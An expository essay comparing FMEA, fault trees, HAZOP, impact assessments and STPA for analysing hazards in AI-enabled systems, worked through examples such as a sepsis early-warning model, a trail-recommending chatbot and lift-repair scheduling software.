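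Much of the value of hazard analysis comes from describing failures precisely. For a program that suggests email replies, "wrong prediction" is too vague to be much use. A reply might be off topic, offensive, gender-biased or too slow to arrive, and each failure has its own consequences and remedies.

### Fault trees

FMEA works forward from the failure of a part to its effects, while fault tree analysis starts with one accident and works back to the events that could cause it. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a passenger trapped in the train door, which can happen if the vision model misses the passenger *and* the pressure sensor fails, *or* if an operator has switched off the safety systems. The chapter gives no probabilities, but engineers who have them can multiply those of independent events joined by "and", and can add those of events joined by "or" when the probabilities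 are small.

Suppose that when someone is standing in the doorway, the model misses that person once in 1,000 times and the sensor fails once in 10,000. The operator has switched off the safety systems once in a million times. Then:

Probability of trapping the passenger ≈ (0.001 × 0.0001) + 0.000001 = 0.0000011

The total is 1.1 in a million, and the operator's override accounts for 1.0 of that. Making the model ten times better would reduce the total only to 1.01 in a million, so a team that wanted safer doors should work on the override first.

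A *minimal cut set* is a group of events that together are enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any one were missing. In this tree, the model's miss and the sensor's failure form one, and the override alone forms the other. The override stands out because no other safeguard backs it up. Requiring a second person to confirm it would add a second event to that cut set.

This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. But a small child's fingers might be both hard for the camera to see and too thin to trigger the sensor. If the sensor failed in a tenth of the cases the model missed, the total would be about 101 in a million, roughly ninety times higher. Engineers seldom know these probabilities well for a learned model. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating the model's failure as a basic event, without guessing at its causes, and using the tree mainly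 to find missing safeguards.

### Guide words for failures nobody has thought of

A team can analyse only the failures it thinks of. Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), which engineers first developed for the chemical industry, helps the team think of them by using a list of guide words, such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *part of*, *early*, *late* and *reverse*.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues set out four steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The organisers define the scope and assemble a team of experts. The team divides the system into elements called nodes, combines guide words with each node's attributes to suggest deviations from the design, and then looks for hazards, causes and remedies. For the train's obstacle detector, *no* suggests missing an obstacle and *late* suggests detecting it too late to brake, but *reverse* may not suggest anything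 useful.

Qi and colleagues argue that HAZOP works well for relatively simple systems but poorly for complex ones that contain learned models. Their version divides such a system into three levels, which they illustrate with an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. The top level covers users, hardware and the flow of data. At this level, *no* combined with *action* describes the vehicle failing to act when its camera data cuts out briefly, which lets the current push it off course. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.

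The next level covers the model's development, including data collection and labelling. Here *less* means too little data rather than too little of a chemical, and *part of* means an incomplete definition or setting. A labelling mistake is a "latent hazard", because it can't cause an accident until the faulty model affects the vehicle's behaviour. The lowest level covers functions within the model, such as extracting features from an image. Other researchers have proposed new guide words for machine learning, including *invalid*, *perturbed* and *incapable*.

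The division into levels prompts the team to examine how people labelled the data, which it might otherwise neglect. But Qi and colleagues demonstrate the method on only one vehicle, so there is little evidence yet that it finds more than an ordinary HAZOP does. HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design, so it leaves out systems whose intended behaviour is harmful.

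### Fairness as something that can fail

A team can get around part of that limit by broadening what it counts as failure. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies use FMEA in internal audits of AI systems before launch. They knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine the ethical risks of AI models or products at production scale. In their version, a system fails if it does not meet the company's declared AI principles, such as avoiding unfair bias. They compare the problem to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. The plant would pass an ordinary reliability check, and a biased AI system might too.

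The auditors first collect known problems with the technology, its data and its models, using published research, technical documents and interviews with designers. Because they are employees, they can examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies usually keep from outsiders. Their findings can support a decision to abandon the product.

If one function of the imaginary hospital system in Microsoft's guide is to predict length of stay equally well for rich and poor patients, then an FMEA would treat predicting stays that are too short for low-income patients as a failure mode. The team would trace it to the hospital's past records and could add a control that compares errors between income groups. Without the fairness function, the model might seem to have worked perfectly. Rismani and colleagues report that other researchers have also applied FMEA to fairness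 and to "social failure modes".

This approach leads engineers to look for the causes of unfairness, but someone has to state fairness as a principle first. Critics have called many companies' AI principles vague, and auditors using this approach will not count a harm as a failure if no principle covers it.

### AI that does not work

Many reported harms don't need such a broad definition, because the system did not do its job. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that scholars and policymakers often assume AI works and go straight to its ethics. For example, auditors of hiring tools concentrate on whether different groups pass at similar rates, and rarely mention whether the tools' predictions are valid. People can weigh a working product's harms against its benefits, but there is much less to discuss if the product doesn't work. It is also often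 easier to measure whether a product works than to settle an ethical dispute.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" reviews 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorts the failures into four groups. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others have engineering flaws, fail only after deployment, or come with false or misleading claims about what they can do.

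Idaho used a formula to set assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to discard two thirds of their records because the data contained errors or made no sense, but they built the formula anyway. Officials who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. In Michigan, an automated system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

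Sometimes failures come from how people use or sell a product. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches more likely. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's facial recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots at its default setting. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. But its marketing had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to change this was buried in manuals.

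These cases give good reason to check whether a system works before debating its wider effects. An impact assessment can include that check, and Microsoft asks in its template for evidence that a system suits its purpose. But an assessor who accepts the developer's evidence too readily may spend a long time studying the side effects of a product that should not have gone on sale.

The cases don't show what share of AI harms comes from failure, because Raji and colleagues selected them as examples of failure. They also use "failure" to mean more than not meeting a specification. One of their examples is a voice recognition system that the Educational Testing Service, an American non-profit organisation, used to look for cheating in English tests taken in Britain. The organisation classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. Raji and colleagues say the system's design put more emphasis on catching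 cheats than on protecting the innocent. The system might have met its specification, in which case the fault was in the specification.

Some of the 2022 argument is out of date. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI premature, partly because developers could not reliably get systems to carry out clear objectives. AI has become far more capable since then, but better models elsewhere don't help someone assessed by a formula built on bad records. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy and applied it to general-purpose AI. It warned that people may rely too heavily on these systems, and that it is difficult to design tests that reflect how they are actually used.

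### Random and systematic failure

Khlaaf favours hazard analysis but objects to applying FMEA, a method from hardware engineering, to AI. Hardware parts fail partly at random, as when radiation makes a component malfunction, and engineers can estimate future failures from how long parts last on average. Software failures are *systematic*, meaning they come from the design and occur whenever certain conditions arise. For example, two parts of a program may interfere with each other by using the same stored value at the wrong moment. Measuring a failure rate will not reveal the design mistake, and Khlaaf considers the problem worse for learned models because of their scale and complexity.

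An occurrence score averaged over all passengers can understate a failure that affects only a small group. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, and the train's model misses every wheelchair user but nobody else. The failure gets a low score because it is rare among all passengers, even though it happens to wheelchair users at every door.

A defender of FMEA can reply that most of the analysis doesn't depend on random failure. A team can ask what happens when the model misses a passenger, and add a pressure sensor, without knowing how often that happens. *Planning for Mistakes* uses FMEA this way while warning against treating a model's mistakes as random. The team can also give wheelchair users their own row, with an occurrence score of 10. This is a good answer, but someone first has to think of wheelchair users, and an impact assessor's list of stakeholders would help with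 that.

Teams can also estimate how often the conditions that trigger a failure, such as fog on a particular route, will occur. But those conditions may change after deployment, and an attacker can create them, for instance with a sticker that the train's model always mistakes for an obstacle. Such estimates help teams set priorities, but they are not a property of the model in the way a failure rate is a property of a steel axle.

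Khlaaf's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that FMEA targets defects in individual components and so can miss dangers that arise from how components work together. Khlaaf would still allow FMEA within a broader framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system, such as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. An FMEA limited to broken parts could have missed the problem with the Mars Polar Lander, whose components all worked as specified. HAZOP would have had a better chance, because *early* is an obvious guide word to apply to the engine shutdown command. Jackson's approach might also have led someone to ask whether a signal from the landing legs always meant that the spacecraft had landed. But both depend on an analyst choosing the right signal or assumption to question, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) studies the interactions directly.

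## The case for working back from losses through the system's controls

A team can consider both people and the system by asking stakeholders what they could lose, then working back through the system to the decisions and commands that could cause each loss. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) follows this order. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) have analysts begin by identifying the stakeholders, finding out what they value and turning each value into a *loss*, an outcome that violates it. A loss can be an injury, pollution, a leak of sensitive information or anything else a stakeholder finds unacceptable.

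An impact assessor would find this step familiar, but in STPA everything the analyst identifies afterwards is linked to the losses it could cause. A programmer who wonders why a requirement exists can trace it back to a loss that someone could suffer. STPA therefore offers an answer to the engineers' objection that impact assessments name harms without tracing their causes, and to the complaint that failure analysis overlooks harm caused by systems that work as designed.

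The method combines the two starting points only if the list of stakeholders is broad. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically consult direct stakeholders such as designers, managers and operators. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses, so a team could follow their handbook without speaking to anyone outside the company. The same is true of a team filling in Microsoft's template.

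### Safety as a property of the whole system

An engineer can find the weight of an aircraft by weighing the parts and adding up the results. Leveson argues that safety can't be worked out this way, because it depends on how the parts interact. System theorists call this kind of property *emergent*.

Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device stopped car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The movement of the ferries disabled the cars, and the ferries could not unload them until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, so testing it in a car park would have found nothing wrong.

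Missing information can cause similar problems. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real plane's nose dips slightly when it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have bought stronger pedals or punished the pilots, but the better remedy was to add the missing movement to the software.

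Leveson introduced an accident model based on these ideas in 2004, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. In this model, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits that keep a system safe, and the failure of a part is only one of several ways this can come about. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts to keep a process within those limits. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which airlines could not do if each chose its own routes and times. Leveson also counts physical barriers, maintenance procedures, government regulation and insurance as forms of control.

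In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies this view to AI, arguing that designers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. For example, the developers of software that predicts crime can adjust its predictions to satisfy some measure of fairness. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. Dobbe would include police practices in the analysis so that it covers the whole loop.

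Dobbe uses the same theory to explain a Dutch scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In control theory, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, information about its current state, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe argues that the Dutch system acted on families by informing decisions about them, but it relied on illegitimate data, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a household, and had no safeguards. If its designers had considered those effects, they could have added a constraint against condemning a family without justification and provided a proper way to appeal.

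The diagnosis is plausible, but Dobbe made it after the scandal. Officials eager to catch cheats might have listed only one loss, the money lost to fraud, and the rest of the analysis would have followed from that.

Dobbe's approach also asks analysts to look beyond human error to the conditions behind it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. Hiring a different driver would have left those problems in place. Dobbe adds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people adapt to pressures such as cost, so somebody has to keep checking that the original limits still hold. Audits, incident investigations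 and reporting systems can help.

### The four steps of the analysis

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an early warning system that a Dutch hospital was developing for premature babies. The system predicts which babies will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening condition that begins after the first week of life. Doctors struggle to recognise it because its signs resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests often detect it late. But prescribing antibiotics too early can also do harm.

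The analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. Losses include the death or injury of a baby and a breach of the baby's medical privacy. A late diagnosis of sepsis is a hazard, because it is a state of the system that can lead to a baby's death. Leveson and Thomas require hazards to describe the state of the whole system and not the fault behind it, so "inaccurate model" would not qualify. An analyst who focused on the model at this stage could easily overlook other causes of a late diagnosis, such as a delayed blood test. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, because aircraft have to fly to do their job.

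The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, which serves as an early safety requirement. In this case, the constraint is that doctors must diagnose sepsis in time to treat it. A second constraint can cover what should happen if the first one fails.

In this step, the analyst also draws the *system boundary*, the line around what the analyst studies and the designers can change. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but can't control the wind that might carry it to a city, so they treat the release as a hazard and the wind as part of the environment. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around data collection, model development and use on the ward.

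The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions, such as a doctor's order for a blood test, run down the page, and feedback, such as the test result, runs up. The diagram can reveal whether the software informs doctors or controls them, which a written description of the software would hide. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, they sit above the warning system and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the system sits above them and the alarm is a control action, even though people still call the system a decision aid.

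In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* is one that would lead to a hazard because it is missing, given when it should not be, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Only continuous actions can have the wrong duration, so the table's example of this uses an insulin pump.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
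|---|---|
| Missing | The system raises no alarm for a baby at high risk |
| Given when it should not be | The system raises an alarm for a baby without sepsis, who then receives unnecessary antibiotics |
| Mistimed | The alarm comes too late for the best treatment |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps delivering insulin after the patient has had enough |

Finally, the analyst works out *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, the warning system might raise so many false alarms that doctors stop paying attention and one ignores a real alarm. The analyst looks for these scenarios by checking the feedback each controller receives, the rule it uses to decide, and its *process model*, meaning its representation of the situation, such as a doctor's beliefs or a program's stored data. Each scenario can lead to a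 new requirement, such as a limit on false alarms.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern, as a diagram in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows. The unsafe control action was the command to shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up. The software's process model was wrong because the landing legs had vibrated as they unfolded, producing the signal that normally indicated touchdown. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that they may have been left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor.

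HAZOP would prompt an analyst to consider an early shutdown, and STPA adds a more systematic search for the false information that could cause one. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They are judging their own method, so comparisons by other people are stronger evidence.

### A chatbot that recommends trails

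In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner tried STPA on a product that few people would think to analyze for safety, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They based it on AllTrails, an existing ChatGPT add-on. A user might ask for a dog-friendly trail in a particular district, and the chatbot would look up trail information and write a reply. The only safeguards the researchers knew of were the developers' written instructions to the language model and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

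The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suggest entries at each step, and they decided which suggestions to pursue. They identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They derived 145 losses from what these stakeholders value, or about seven per stakeholder. They then looked for conditions that could lead to each loss and found 1,159 hazards, many of them similar, which they merged into 50. The model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars.

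Some hazards were obvious, such as incorrect information from the model. The researchers say that without the analysis they would not have thought of others, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Even an accurate answer to a hiker's question could send more people through a fragile habitat.

Standard STPA examines the controls a system already has, but this chatbot had very few, so the researchers used the second step to design new ones. For each hazard, they found between 10 and 15 possible designs to prevent it, make it less likely, keep it from causing a loss or make the loss less severe. They pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, no central place to monitor the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent or see their data. Their new controls included a monitoring dashboard and user feedback on recommendations.

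The researchers then looked for ways their own controls could fail. Data scientists might switch to a new version of the language model too early, trusting its general improvements without checking how it worked with the trail database. More basically, nobody was required to look at the dashboard. An operator might also stop paying attention after too many notifications. The researchers responded with automated alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones, and a person responsible for checking in with the operator every month. This is the most persuasive part of the example, because a team filling in an impact assessment could easily write "monitor performance" beside a harm without considering how the monitoring might fail.

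Hong and colleagues extended standard STPA to cover indirect stakeholders, minor losses as well as severe ones, and hazards beyond the usual system boundary. They used a language model to make the extra work manageable, but still found that the lists soon became overwhelming. Using a language model also creates its own dangers, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) investigates by applying STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA.

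The trail study is a position paper that argues developers should make hazard analysis routine, using the chatbot as an illustration. It didn't compare STPA with another method, for example by giving a second team the same chatbot and an impact assessment form, so it can't show which hazards only STPA would have found. The number of hazards doesn't measure the quality of the analysis either. One of them, "The system lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution more than a dangerous state, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution this early can lead a team to overlook better ones. The study also includes no controls for the fragile habitats, its best example of harm to something outside the product, which leaves open what the developers could have done about that harm.

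### Three systems under PHASE

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA more extensively. They developed their version, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), through three case studies. Besides the sepsis warning, they analysed a Canadian project to automate insulin doses for people with diabetes. That system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and it would adjust doses without a person's approval. In the third case, artists used text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos, and the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

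Each case includes a hazard that someone who checked only the model would probably miss:

- A clinician misdiagnoses a baby. An audit might find that the sepsis model is acceptably accurate, but the clinician could still trust an imperfect alarm too much or misunderstand it.
- The insulin system delivers too large a dose. The dosing software could choose the right dose for the reading it receives while a faulty glucose monitor supplies the wrong reading.
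- An artist can't generate an image. The product has filters that screen prompts and finished pictures, and a team that reuses a filter setting from another product may block legitimate requests, including prompts common in marginalised communities. The image model itself would be working normally.

These examples show that STPA has an advantage over checking a model in isolation, which is fairly easy to improve on. An ordinary fault tree would also include a broken glucose monitor. The misread alarm is better evidence for STPA because the loss could occur without any part breaking.

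PHASE changes each step of STPA. Analysts using PHASE count social harms, such as lost privacy or creativity, as losses alongside injuries and poor performance. They draw boundaries around processes such as preparing data, because developers control which data they use but not exactly what a model learns from them. A component's position in the control structure can change, as the sepsis alarm's does when a hospital makes it compulsory. The loss scenarios cover models that change through retraining, updates or new uses while their safeguards stay the same. According to Rismani and colleagues, analysts using traditional STPA don't typically consider such changes, because they apply the method to systems with fixed capabilities.

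Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for the method. Analysts can find hazards that arise from the system as a whole, and they can consider social causes and harms alongside technical ones. They can also trace a harm to the people able to prevent it. If the sepsis system contributes to a misdiagnosis, for instance, the cause might be a gap in the data, a badly trained model or a doctor who did not understand the alarm, and a different group would be responsible for each. Finally, analysts can update the diagram as the system changes and look for new hazards.

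The case for traceability seems strong, since it follows from how the method links its lists. The evidence for the other benefits is weaker. The lead author carried out the analyses and then reflected on what they had made possible, checking the work with co-authors and subject experts and against published research. This shows what an experienced analyst can do with PHASE, but a product team with less time and training might get less out of it.

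A separate study, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, describes how harm could arise without any malfunction. It used STPA to examine the risk scores that many American doctors and pharmacists consult before supplying drugs such as opioids. The scores' stated goal was to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but their developers had optimised them to detect drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or misuse. A doctor worried about a patient's score might refuse treatment, and the patient might then turn to something more dangerous. The analysts noticed the mismatch in the first steps, when they compared the system's goal with what it measured. But other researchers had already found it, and the analysts had drawn on earlier research about these scores, so this was an easier test of STPA than an unfamiliar system would have been.

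### Boundaries, control and contested harms

Where an analyst draws the boundary strongly affects what STPA can find. Rismani and colleagues first examined the automated loop between the dosing software, the pump and the patient. They identified 17 unsafe control actions, none of which directly involved a social or ethical risk. When they widened the boundary to include the design of the software, they found that developers might train it in a simulation that left out patients from underrepresented groups.

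Boundaries are particularly difficult to draw for tools with many uses. Rismani and colleagues concede that "use of the demo" would be too vague a boundary for a text-to-image model, because it would not show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead draw the boundary around a specific output, such as a storyboard, where someone chooses the prompts, sets the filters and decides whether to publish. This makes the analysis workable, but it covers little of what other people might do with the same model. Dobbe widens the boundary to include institutions such as regulators, so that somebody is responsible for hazards the designers can't control, but admits that the flexibility of AI systems makes such arrangements hard to design.

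STPA also describes relationships in terms of control and feedback, which suits machines better than groups of people. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss nuances in how people make decisions together and influence one another. Critics of highly autonomous AI object that nobody may have meaningful control over it, which is a more serious problem. Rismani and colleagues reply that a control diagram would at least show where control is missing, and could help analysts identify inherently unsafe systems. Identifying them helps only if somebody is willing to cancel the project.

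The method works less well for harms that are spread across society. A recommender system might contribute to political polarisation through millions of ordinary suggestions, none of which is dangerous on its own. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state the system should never enter, but a recommender system is meant to recommend things that people want to see. The analyst could set a limit on some measure of polarisation across all users, but would then have to show that the platform could measure and influence it.

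When Jatho and colleagues analysed police use of facial recognition, they found that social harms often fall on many different stakeholders and are hard to trace to one misbehaving part. They therefore analysed losses that individuals experience, such as a wrongful arrest, separately from losses that exist only at the level of society. They also considered the scale of use. A system that is 99.9% accurate would still misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, instead considered only losses suffered by an AI developer, because they thought that including society's losses would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

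People may also disagree about whether something is a loss. A plane crash clearly is, but a stricter image filter might protect a company's reputation while frustrating an artist. STPA can record both losses and show which setting causes each, but it doesn't rank them. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders do that. Rismani and colleagues accept that STPA can't force an analyst to consider every social harm, but they argue that writing a list of losses at the start lets others see and challenge omissions. This helps only if the people who would object can see the list.

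Two careful analysts may produce different results from the same information. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for methods that depend on judgement, and say the written steps are there so that others can check those judgements. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their hazards and loss scenarios. That should catch omissions such as a forgotten blood test or a missing group of patients, but it will help less when analysts disagree about whether a blocked image is a loss or the filter working as intended.

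## One system analysed in three ways

Applying all three kinds of analysis to one small system shows more clearly what each would find. The example here is the story that opens *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where "RAI" stands for responsible AI. A company installs software that predicts when its lifts will break down and schedules their repairs. David, a disabled employee, is the only person who uses the building's accessible lift. The software learns that this lift is rarely used and keeps postponing its repairs in favour of the busy main lifts. David complains as the lift becomes unreliable, but the system marks his complaints as low priority. During the annual shareholder meeting, the lift breaks down and traps him for hours. Dozens of other buildings that use the same software turn out to have neglected their accessible lifts too.

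A language model invented this story, so it is not evidence of how often software neglects lifts. Nahar and colleagues built a tool that generates such stories and showed the stories to practitioners in an experiment. The tool pairs types of harm with stakeholders, including some a team might overlook, and picks out the most severe results. An impact assessor works in much the same way, so the example probably favours impact assessment.

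The story doesn't give the software's rule, so the rule and all the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that David uses a wheelchair, and that the software ranks repairs like this:

priority = probability of breakdown in the next month × trips per day

A main lift with a 2% chance of breaking down and 2,000 trips a day scores 0.02 × 2,000 = 40. The accessible lift has a 50% chance of breaking down but makes only four trips a day, so it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the mechanics go to the main lift instead.

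An owner who wanted to inconvenience as few people as possible might reasonably choose this rule, because the score is roughly the number of daily trips at risk. But the accessible lift will hardly ever reach the front of the queue. Even if it were certain to break down, it would score only 4, and a main lift with more than a 0.2% chance of breaking down would outrank it. The accessible lift's score can even fall as its condition gets worse. If David stops going out for lunch because he no longer trusts the lift, four trips a day become two and the score drops from 2 to 1.

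### Looking for failures

A team carrying out an FMEA would list the software's functions: receiving sensor readings from each lift, estimating the chance of a breakdown, counting trips, ranking the lifts and sending out mechanics. The team would then work out how each function could fail.

One possibility is a stale sensor feed. If a lift's sensors stop transmitting and the software keeps using last week's readings, a motor that has since worn out will still look healthy. The team might score this 6 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, because old readings look just like new ones on a screen. The risk priority number is 6 × 3 × 7 = 126. This finding is useful because a stale feed could affect any lift in the building and the remedy is cheap. The programmers can date each reading and have the software raise an alert when the latest one is too old.

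The neglect of the accessible lift doesn't appear in the table because the software didn't fail. The ranking function is supposed to put the highest score first, and it put 40 ahead of 2. The treatment of David's complaints doesn't appear either. If the programmers decided that each complaint should take the priority of the lift it concerns, the software sorted his correctly.

The lift did fail, and an FMEA of its machinery would include a motor that stops between floors, with a trapped passenger as the effect. But the team would probably recommend regular maintenance, which the software keeps postponing. The team could also add "keep the building accessible to wheelchair users" to the software's functions, much as Raji and colleagues added fairness to theirs. Neglecting the lift would then count as a failure, but only because someone had already thought of wheelchair users.

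### Looking for people who could be harmed

A team using Microsoft's impact assessment template would begin with stakeholders. The building manager and the mechanics are easy to identify. Passengers are easier to miss because Microsoft prompts teams to consider whom a system makes predictions about, and this software makes predictions only about lifts. A hurried team might conclude that it affects nobody in particular, but a more careful one would list passengers, and the questions about demographic groups should then lead it to wheelchair users. The team could record that they might be unable to reach their desks or might get stuck in a badly maintained lift.

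The team would also have to decide which of Microsoft's fairness goals apply. The goal on quality of service fits better than the one on allocation, because it applies when some groups might get worse service and the team could remedy this by building the system differently. The allocation goal covers resources and opportunities in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, and a mechanic's visit doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Whichever goal the team chooses, it has now used the assessment to identify the person whom the FMEA left out.

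It is less likely to reveal the stale feed, because Microsoft's question about failures concerns only the system as a whole. A team could write that the software might fail to predict a breakdown, and describe how that would affect passengers, without finding out why the software might fail. An assessor with an engineering background might look for the cause, but the template doesn't require it.

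The team could easily miss the complaints rule too, which would undermine its own remedy. In the mitigations column, it might write that passengers can report problems to the building manager. David did report problems, but his reports went to the bottom of the same queue as his lift.

### Working back from a loss

An analyst using STPA would start with losses. Two are enough here: a person is injured or trapped (L-1), and a person can't get to their place of work (L-2). Leveson and Thomas write a hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses it could cause. For the lifts, this gives:

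Hazard: the building has no reliable step-free route to an occupied floor [L-1, L-2]

Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to describe hazards as departures from a specified function, because the function itself may be unsafe. An analyst who wrote "the software ranks the lifts incorrectly" would have assumed that ranking them correctly was safe, and would have overlooked David at the first step.

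Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the building must have a reliable step-free route to every occupied floor. Another constraint is that if the route is lost, someone must find out and help anyone who is stranded. Neither constraint specifies a solution. Where the handbook's examples need a time limit that nobody has worked out yet, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined").

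In the control structure for the lifts, the building manager oversees the software, which sends out mechanics to repair the lifts. Sensor readings, trip counts and complaints come back as feedback. The unsafe control action is that the software doesn't order a repair when the only step-free route is degraded. The condition about the step-free route is essential, because postponing the same repair on one of four main lifts might only mean a short wait for passengers. Rismani and colleagues also noticed in their own case studies that an action's safety often depended on its social setting and not just on technical timing.

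The analyst then looks for reasons why the software might not order the repair. The score does not reflect whether passengers have another way up. The sensor feed might be stale, so the failure identified in the FMEA is one cause of this hazard. The manager could overrule the software, but might not know anything was wrong, because the complaints stay at the bottom of the queue.

To find missing feedback, Leveson and Thomas work out what each controller is responsible for, what information that requires, and where the information could come from. In their aircraft example, a brake controller has to respond to skids, so it needs information about skidding, which can come from wheel-speed sensors. The lift software has to order repairs in time to the lift that provides the only step-free route, but its data doesn't identify that lift. A fixed list would not be enough, because a lift can become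 the only route when another one closes for refurbishment. The manager needs to know when the software has made a bad decision, so complaints about access should reach the manager without passing through the ranking.

The analyst can now write a requirement that programmers can test. For example, the software must order a repair within a day whenever the only step-free route has more than a 5% chance of breaking down, whatever the other lifts' scores. A designer might prefer to keep a single formula and give extra weight to trips on the accessible lift. To match a score of 40, each of those trips would have to count as 20 trips on a main lift if the chance of breakdown were 50%, and as 100 if it were 10%. With a fixed weight of 20, the accessible lift would not reach that score until its chance of breakdown was 50%, whereas the requirement sets an explicit limit of 5%.

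### The results side by side

| Problem | FMEA | Impact assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feed goes stale | Found, with a score of 126 | Not found | Found, as one reason for a missed repair |
| Software keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift | Not found, because no function failed | Harm to the wheelchair user found, but not how the ranking causes it | Found, as a repair not ordered when the only step-free route is degraded |
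| Complaints take the lift's low priority | Not found | Not found | Found, as missing feedback to the manager |
| Likely change | Raise an alert when readings are old | Look after accessible lifts and let passengers report problems | Set a limit for repairs to the only step-free route and send access complaints to the manager |

STPA does best here, but the comparison favours it because anyone who has read the story already knows what to look for, which a real analyst would not. The result also depended on the choice of losses. If the owner had listed only lost trips, the analyst would have treated a broken main lift as the main danger and might have approved the ranking. The analyses here are also very short. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher carried out three FMEAs and three STPAs on the development of a text-to-image system, each taking 10 to 12 hours. An FMEA of that length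 would produce many more rows for the lifts, but it would still miss the neglect unless someone had listed access as a function.

### Harm without failure

The lift software illustrates Khlaaf's argument that harm can come from a system's intended behaviour as well as from failures. Testing can show that a system meets its requirements, but a system that meets all of them can still be unsafe if the behaviour they specify is harmful.

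The lift story is fictional, but a single possible case is enough to disprove the claim that meeting requirements guarantees safety. It doesn't show how often systems meet their requirements and are still unsafe, but there are real cases. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as planned for a test. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a better-placed live missile. It did what its designers intended, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about this feature.

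An engineer might reply that the lift's requirement was wrong, and that ordinary testing would have caught the problem if the specification had included step-free access. This is partly right. Once the 5% rule is in the specification, neglecting the accessible lift is an ordinary failure to meet it. A tester can check for this by entering a 50% chance of breakdown for the accessible lift and 2% for a main lift, and seeing which one the software sends a mechanic to.

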